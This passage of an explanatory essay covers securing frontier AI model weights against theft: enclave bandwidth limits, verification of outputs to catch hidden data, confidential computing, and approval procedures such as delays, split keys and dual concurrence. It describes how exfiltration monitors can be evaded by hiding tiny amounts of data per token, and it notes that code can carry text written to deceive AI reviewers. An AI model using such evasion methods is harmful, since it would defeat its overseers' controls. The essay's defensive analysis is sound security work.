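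Thiergart and colleagues' limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs it has to send. Where that isn't true, they say the company needs other controls. They suggest removing the model's working notes from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for a weaker model outside to carry out.

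Compressing the answers also helps. Rinberg, Carrell and their colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, reduced the text of real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size without losing any of it. In a more extreme method they tried, a small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and the protected model replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the enclave, fewer than it takes to send a single word.

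With ten such answers, Anthropic's small model Haiku solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the larger Opus had got right, depending on the test. But Haiku often improved almost as much when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its work. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. The method is an interesting way to run a model behind a very low limit, but nobody has yet shown that it works well enough for everyday research.

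For a public service, the limit has to be high enough to serve all the customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sends out a terabyte a day. A thief who controlled the provider's servers and could use all of that traffic could steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

The researchers propose checking that the answers are genuine. A language model picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same words. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its words, and comparing the two results reveals the changes. Small differences between chips leave some room to hide data, but in a test on a model with 30 billion weights,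 the researchers cut that room to under 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days.

That figure is for an uncompressed model. If the thief first shrank it 16-fold, 200 days would become 12 or 13.

Checking outputs also does little to protect small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test of each outgoing response that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Some thieves who knew the seed still went undetected for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. A developer that encrypts its weights therefore can't rely on a bandwidth limit to protect the key.

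### Keeping the weights encrypted while they run

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, loading a model would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them. An administrator can copy the encrypted file but can't run it.
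2. As the accelerator starts up, it records fingerprints of the software it loads. It signs this record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed proof of what is running is called attestation.
3. The system that holds the decryption key checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that accelerator can open.
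4. The accelerator blocks the host, the ordinary computer it is attached to, from reading its memory. Only then does it decrypt the weights and start work.
5. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read that memory again. It also encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators, since a large model runs on many chips at once.

In this design, no person gets access to the plaintext weights, so nobody has to approve it. An engineer who controls the host can restart the machine or replace a cable but can't read the model. If someone alters the software, its fingerprint changes and the machine never receives the key to decrypt the weights.

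Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes accelerators that support confidential computing themselves from designs that connect a protected area of the CPU to an accelerator. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still relied on the CPU. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators needed the CPU's protected area to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who broke into that area might reach the weights even if the accelerator had no flaw.

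Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That may be reasonable for a bank renting computers in a well-guarded data centre, but it means the promise doesn't cover an attack by a technician who opens the machine with the right equipment. The weights are unencrypted inside the chip while it calculates, so the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory. This protection could include erasing the data when someone interferes.

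The last gap is harder to close with better packaging. A model runs as a long sequence of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or moving a result to another part of memory. Each operation can be on the approved list and harmless on its own. But a compromised host that chooses their order might use one operation to move some weights to where results normally go, and another to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

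They see two promising approaches. The accelerator could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these don't leak data, whether run separately or together. A company could merge operations without waiting for chipmakers, but its engineers would have to write more complicated software. The authors don't know whether either approach would work for training, everyday use and interpretability research.

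Chips with these features will also take years to arrive, because a manufacturer has to include the features before it finalises the design. Even then, the developer would still depend on the manufacturer's internal controls. Under the draft, accelerators accept only firmware (the chip's built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, so someone who misused the manufacturer's signing key could undermine the protection without approval from anyone at the developer.

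### Approving programs instead of people

With these controls in place, approvals to move a whole model become rare. Suppose a developer keeps its newest model at five sites and sends each a new version every month. That is 60 transfers a year, or just over one a week, compared with the 10,000 access requests in the earlier example. With so few transfers, staff could spend a day checking each drive's destination. The draft also requires two people to authorise such operations.

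Requests to run code remain common because engineers still need to fix faults, make the model faster and try new ways of training it, and each change to a program inside the enclave needs a new signature. Thiergart and colleagues don't discuss how this changes approvers' work, but their rules imply that approvers' most frequent decisions are now about code, and that these decisions carry most of the risk.

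A wrongly signed program can do more harm than a wrongly approved visit. The thief's access expired after two hours, but a signed program can run continuously until someone removes it, and its presence would have a plausible explanation. At one megabyte a second, it could send out a one-terabyte model in under two weeks, or in a day if it compressed the weights first.

Code is still easier to judge than a colleague's honesty, because an approver can ask what a program would do no matter who runs it. The program also stays the same during review, so a reviewer outside the team can test it for a week, and the signature guarantees that the enclave runs the version they reviewed. Engineers can reuse a signed tool, so one careful review can replace many hurried approvals.

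Instead of writing ten diagnostic programs, the engineer with the garbled text might ask for one tool that reports the average and largest values in whichever part of the model the user selects. But a more flexible tool is harder to approve, because reviewers have to consider every input it might receive, including ones the engineer never mentioned. For example, a signed program that runs whatever instructions it finds in a text file would allow interactive coding again, under a valid signature.

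The evidence on code review suggests that people will miss some of these problems, and they may review a smaller share of changes as AI writes more code. AI reviewers could read everything, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that code from outside may contain text written to deceive AI reviewers. Formal verification, which the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked ninth in importance, aims to prove that a system can't do certain things, such as send out data without authorisation. These proofs would be most practical for small programs, which is another reason to keep the code in an enclave short.

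A request to raise the outbound limit deserves as much suspicion as a request to move the model. It would look like routine network maintenance, and a team whose agents needed more bandwidth would have a good reason to make it. But at 100 megabytes a second, a terabyte of uncompressed weights can leave in less than three hours. A developer should treat approving any increase, even for an afternoon, as approving the release of a copy of the model.

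### What the limits cost

The limits would be hardest on interpretability research, because the researchers want to study the kind of data that the enclave holds back. Suppose a model produces 10,000 two-byte internal numbers in each of 100 layers for every token it reads. That makes two megabytes per token. The internal numbers for a 1,000-token text would take 33 minutes to leave the enclave at one megabyte a second, and more than 11 days at two kilobytes a second.

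Researchers would therefore have to analyse the data inside and take out only a chart or a summary. But they often don't know what to look for until they have seen the previous result, and every new analysis would need testing and a signature. They could explore on a weaker model outside the enclave and request signatures only for the analyses worth repeating on the protected model. This wouldn't help with behaviour that appears only in the strongest model, which may be what safety researchers most want to understand.

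Training across several data centres may be infeasible because the sites have to keep exchanging updates, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model. At one megabyte a second, exchanging a terabyte would take 11.6 days. The draft includes a speculative suggestion to carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, which might suit some kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

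Daily deliveries would also remove part of the benefit of having few transfers to approve. If two sites each sent the other a drive every day, approvers would have to authorise 730 transfers a year instead of a few dozen. Nobody can tell by looking at an encrypted terabyte whether it contains updates or the model itself, and the approvers would soon authorise the drives out of habit.

Thiergart and colleagues also aren't sure whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand an attack by a capable state. In their draft, each link has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic, but this may not be enough. They also haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack.

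Suitable accelerators may not be available in time. Before they are, a developer could build enclaves and limit outbound network traffic, so that a wrong approval would no longer let someone send a whole model out over the network in an afternoon. But anyone able to read the machines' memory could still read the weights, and the traffic limit wouldn't stop them from carrying the weights out on a drive.

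## Redesigning the approvals that remain

Even with weight enclaves and bandwidth limits, somebody has to approve moving a model to another data centre, signing new code for the machines that hold it, and raising a limit on what can leave. Approvers can still be friends of the requester, in a hurry, or wrong, and each problem needs its own remedy.

### Approvers who don't share the deadline

Casinos assume that some of their staff are thieves. *Preventing Insider Theft* (Bunn and Glynn, 2013) draws on interviews with security managers at several American casinos and pharmaceutical factories. One manager joked that rejecting everyone with a questionable past would rule out 90 percent of applicants in Las Vegas.

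Casinos therefore use a rule called dual concurrence. Pedersen, summarising the same research, explains that two people from different organisations within the casino must agree before anyone enters the vault or moves cash or chips, and both must sign for the count. Two cashiers wouldn't be enough. One of the people watching the count often works for the state's gaming commission.

Casinos also keep the guards on the floor separate from the team that watches the cameras. The camera team doesn't report to the general manager, in case the general manager is involved in wrongdoing. Its members have to know how to play every table game so that they can recognise cheating.

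An AI developer could copy both features by training a few security engineers to read the code that runs its models and having them report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. But their knowledge would quickly become outdated. The developer could instead rotate engineers into the reviewing job for six months at a time, although reviewers who expect to return to their old team may still be reluctant to upset it.

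The casino evidence is thin because Bunn and Glynn spoke to managers at a small number of sites, all anonymous, and had no measure of how many thefts dual concurrence prevents. Outsiders can also bring risks. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane in 2015, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit. A European pilots' association objected that the extra person might not know how to fly and might not have passed a pilot's background checks. A developer can avoid most of this problem by giving outside reviewers the power to refuse a request but no access to the weights.

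Rotating approvers helps when a thief has an accomplice among them. With 12 approvers, a thief who can choose the approver will always pick the accomplice, but has only a 1 in 12 chance of getting the accomplice if software assigns approvers at random. A thief who can cancel a request and submit it again gets another draw each time, and after 12 draws the chance is about 65 percent. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same approver.

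The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues repeats standard US government advice to consider rotating these duties. It also requires at least one of the two people in any operation on the weights to be a custodian, someone with the highest of the draft's five levels of clearance. Custodians fill in a long background form modelled on the government's, and the company interviews them and their references. It screens them again every 13 months (every 18 for ordinary staff), closely monitors their work on the protected systems and restricts what they can do after they leave.

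A custodian is probably harder to bribe than an ordinary colleague, but may be no better at judging code. The draft doesn't require the custodian to come from another reporting line, or settle whether the requester may count as one of the two people. A careful developer would require a separate reporting line and not count the requester. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is enough against a capable nation-state, and they aren't sure how much monitoring employers can do in California and Illinois, which restrict it. Rotation also works less well here, because a company with only four custodians can't spread the duty widely.

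### A second administrator who repeats the work

All these approvers still start from the requester's account of what needs doing. In *Two-Person Control Administration*, Potter, Bellovin and Nieh tested an alternative in which a second administrator repeats the change independently. Their system, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), applies a change only if both administrators' files match. If the files differ, it shows both administrators the differences so they can correct them.

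The researchers asked nine experienced computer users to carry out 11 tasks. They counted the results of eight tasks as equivalent, although in two of those some users had made different changes. Two other tasks produced unwanted mismatches. In one, users installed a program that creates a different random key each time. In the other, users edited a settings file in different ways, and the software counted an added comment as a difference even though it had no practical effect.

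In the last task, users had to plant a backdoor, a hidden way back into the system. No two did it the same way, so the comparison exposed every backdoor. In real use, an honest administrator wouldn't plant one, and the mismatch would be just as clear. But Pedersen points out that two administrators who agreed on the same backdoor would pass the comparison. A thief could also use the conversation after a mismatch to persuade an honest partner to copy the malicious change.

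Potter and colleagues admit that ISE-T is too expensive for many companies. They also say that administrators need another method for exploratory changes made to diagnose a subtle malfunction, such as the one behind the garbled text. Two engineers' attempts would match only if one followed the other's script, and that engineer would then no longer be an independent check.

Having a second person repeat the entry works better for moving a model. That person could take the model version and destination from the company's deployment plan and enter them without seeing what the requester entered. This would catch a requester who had substituted another destination. It wouldn't have prevented Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment, because everyone involved would have made the same mistake.

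### Delay, exact consent and separate keys

A developer can't recall a copy of the weights, but it can delay an approved transfer, for example by two working days. Like the time locks that bankers recommended for vaults in 1904, the delay would apply even to someone who had persuaded every approver. It should count only working days because thieves tend to strike at weekends, as Bangladesh Bank found.

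The delay is useful only if people who might recognise a false request hear about it in time. The software should notify the manager of the destination site, the team responsible for the model and the security staff, and let any of them stop the transfer. If the site manager replies that the site didn't request the weights, nobody has to judge whether the requester is honest.

The approval also has to cover one exact action. An approver who agrees to "copy the new model to the new site" leaves the requester free to choose the file, the program that copies it and the machines that receive it. The approval should instead name:

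- the hash of the file
- the signed version of the program that will copy it
- the identities of the receiving machines, which their chips can prove
- the time at which permission expires.

The approvers sign this record with their own keys, and the copying program won't run if any detail differs from it. People can't tell from a hash which model it belongs to, so approvers need a separate catalogue to look it up. Bybit's signers also approved an exact instruction, but the only readable description of it came from a web page the thieves controlled.

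The developer can also have one pair of people approve shipping an encrypted copy of the weights and different people approve decrypting it. If the first pair wrongly approves a shipment, the thief can't run the model until the others release the key.

The developer can split the key between two custodians so that neither can release it alone. The custodians need separate devices and preferably separate locations. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* points out that one person who knew both passwords could type them into the same login screen, and could just as easily insert two smartcards.

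Thiergart and colleagues would accept either split keys or software that waits for several people's approval. Split keys are safer because an administrator who tampers with the approval software still doesn't have the whole key. But the parts should be combined inside hardware that neither custodian can read.

### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

Most requests don't need this much care. For routine work, the developer can write fixed rules and let software apply them. A rule might let any engineer on the team run a signed diagnostic tool that returns only averages and error messages. The engineer with the garbled text could then start work immediately, and nobody would have to guess the motive behind "debugging inference." Permission would expire at the end of the day. Requests that could release a copy of the weights would never qualify for automatic approval.

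Fixed rules need cumulative limits, because a thief can break a large theft into small permitted steps. The casino managers told Bunn and Glynn that a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day without anyone noticing, and that small losses weren't worth the cost of preventing them. An AI developer can't tolerate small losses as easily, because a thief who takes enough small pieces of the weights will have the whole model.

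Suppose the rules let each person take out ten megabytes a day in total. A two-terabyte model compressed 16-fold would be 125 gigabytes, so one thief would need about 34 years to take it out. But if the thief could start 1,000 AI agents, each with its own allowance, the theft would take less than two weeks. An agent's output should therefore count towards the allowance of the person who started it.

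With fewer decisions to make, people can also spend more time on each. If every request gets a two-hour review, 10,000 requests a year take 20,000 hours, which is the work of about eleven full-time reviewers at 1,800 hours each. If only 40 requests need such a review, they take 80 hours, or two weeks of one person's time.

A company that trains frontier models could easily afford eleven reviewers, but they would spend their days reading honest requests, and people miss rare bad requests under those conditions. Engineers would also have to wait for answers. With only 40 requests, the developer could assign two people to each for two full days and use 1,280 hours, less than one full-time job.

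Monthly updates to five sites take 60 transfers a year, so to get down to 40, the developer would have to limit each site to eight. New code for the enclaves also needs review. If engineers submitted 500 programs a year, two-hour reviews would take another 1,000 hours, and some programs would need far longer. A developer should add up these hours before promising careful review, because reviewers without enough time will approve requests with less scrutiny.

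### Credit for refusing, and a way to act quickly

Having enough time doesn't help if the approver still suffers consequences for every delay. Bunn and Glynn recommend rewarding attention to security. The casino managers they interviewed doubted that ordinary staff would report anything short of obvious misconduct, even though they knew theft was a constant threat.

A developer could give approvers credit for justified refusals when deciding promotions. Someone outside the project would have to judge which refusals were justified. Rewarding every refusal would encourage approvers to reject good requests, just as rewarding speed encourages them to accept bad ones. An approver who sends back a request because the destination doesn't match the deployment plan should get credit even if the mismatch turns out to be a typing error.

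Real thefts will be too rare to give approvers much practice. The developer could mix ten planted bad requests a year with the 40 real ones, which would add 20 hours of reviewing. Approvers would then expect to find something wrong in about one in five requests. Ten tests are too few to establish a low miss rate, but if approvers let four of them through, the developer will know it has a problem.

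Some situations can't wait for these approvals, and engineers will invent a shortcut if the developer doesn't provide one. RAND warned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach sensitive information in an emergency or for legal reasons. This access can bypass many other defences at once, and some of the people who have it aren't technically skilled.

ISE-T has a quick route for times when only one administrator is available. The system applies that person's changes immediately and logs them with the number of the fault report, so that the second administrator can later compare what happened with what was supposed to happen. Potter and colleagues concede that a malicious administrator could do damage before the second administrator checked the log.

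For model weights, that delay rules out a quick way to release a copy. A developer could still let one person act alone to cut a network link, cancel someone's access or shut down a machine. Someone could abuse those powers too, just as the Germanwings co-pilot used a lock meant to stop hijackers to keep the captain out. But a developer can restart a machine that someone shut down for no good reason.

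If the building holding the model is on fire, the developer should accept losing that copy and restore the model from another site. The outage may cost a lot of money, but it will end, while a leak can't be undone.

### One copy for a second data centre

Suppose a developer has opened a second data centre with its own weight enclave, and researchers there need the newest model. The request could go like this:

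1. On Monday, an engineer enters the model's hash, the version of the copying program, the receiving machines and the reason. The software recognises that this would release a copy, so no fixed rule can approve it.
2. The software assigns a reviewer from another reporting line and a custodian. Each looks up the model and destination in the deployment plan. The reviewer calls the manager of the new site, using a number from the company directory instead of one in the request.
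3. By Monday evening, both have signed the exact record. The software notifies everyone who could object, and the two-day wait begins.
4. On Thursday, the signed program checks the file against the approved hash and writes an encrypted copy to a drive. The custodian and another authorised person stay in the room throughout.
5. Two people carry the drive to the new site, where staff check its serial number and seal.
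6. On Friday, the receiving machines prove their identity and show which software they are running. Two custodians who had no part in the shipment then release their parts of the key to those machines only.
7. Staff erase the drive and any temporary copies. Someone who took no part in the transfer compares the approvals with the logs at both sites.

The encryption in step four protects against carelessness as well as theft. RAND cites a 2017 case in which a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Step seven matters because temporary copies and backups often get less protection than the main copy, and the security team may not know they exist.

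These checks block several ways the engineer could steal the weights. If the engineer gives a false destination, the site manager won't recognise it. If the engineer swaps the file after approval, its hash will no longer match the approved one. A stolen drive contains only encrypted data, and a machine running altered software won't receive the key.

After a properly approved transfer, the thief's best remaining chance is probably at the new site. An accomplice there who can read a running machine's memory can get the weights without anyone's approval, so the developer shouldn't send the model until the new enclave is as well protected as the old one.

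The whole process takes a working week, most of it waiting. With two reviewers spending two hours on each transfer, 40 such transfers a year would need 160 hours of reviewing. A developer that plans its data centres months in advance can wait a week, but if it decides on Thursday to launch on Friday, its managers will want an exception.

### What can still defeat the approvals

Collusion remains possible. A thief who recruits the reviewer and the custodian can get the encrypted copy shipped, and can get it decrypted by recruiting two more custodians. Any of those four people might report the attempt. Someone outside the group still has to be watching, because the records of a corrupt approval may look perfect. Bunn and Glynn describe a casino where surveillance staff noticed a waitress spending too much time near one gaming table, and the casino eventually found that she and a dealer were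 stealing chips together.

Coercion is harder to detect because the people involved may be trustworthy. In the Northern Bank robbery, the two key holders' families were held hostage. The key holders went to work as usual, stayed until their colleagues left at six, and then let the robbers in to empty the vault. Two authorised people had used two keys, as the bank intended. Pedersen notes that the early American sources on two-person control were about finding honest employees and didn't cover how an attacker might coerce one through their family.

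Spreading the keys among more people and places makes coercion harder. One of the keys that would restore the internet's address system after a disaster is split into shares held by people around the world, and at least five of them are needed to recover it. A gang would have to threaten five people in different countries at the same time. The two-day wait also helps, because the gang would have to hold its hostages for that long, while other staff could stop the transfer.

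Custodians could also agree on a distress signal. Pedersen describes a procedure for opening a credit union in which one employee goes in alone while another watches from outside and calls the police if the first doesn't come back in time. But a custodian whose child is a hostage may not dare to signal. The keys should therefore be arranged so that the custodian can't comply quickly, and the company should publicize this, because otherwise attackers may learn it only after taking the child.

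The last weakness is that anyone who can change the approval rules can get around them. An administrator might add an accomplice to the list of approvers or cut the waiting period to zero. Potter and colleagues observe that a rogue administrator can replace the software that enforces the separation of duties, an attack that researchers had described more than 30 years earlier. An outsider who takes over the system that issues login credentials can create as many approvers as the rules require.

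In 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator who alone held the access keys, locked San Francisco's government out of its networks for weeks. He withheld the keys even after his arrest, and eventually gave them to the mayor in person. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, administered some of the bureau's counterintelligence computers and could check whether investigators suspected him. Administrators therefore shouldn't be able to read or edit the records that would expose them.

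Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a US government security control that requires two people to authorise changes to chosen parts of a system. A developer should go further and require the same reviewers and the same delay for any change to the approval rules as for the release of a copy. The old rules should stay in force until the delay ends. Otherwise, a thief could remove the delay and copy the model the same day.

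Executives can still dismiss the reviewers or order everyone to approve a transfer. The SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify that its buildings meet the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification means much. Casinos have outside oversight, because a gaming commission can send someone to the count. An AI developer could give an outside body one of the parts needed to decrypt a shipped model, so that even its chief executive couldn't ship a usable copy without that body's consent. The outside body could then delay the company's work or come under government pressure, so few developers are likely to volunteer.
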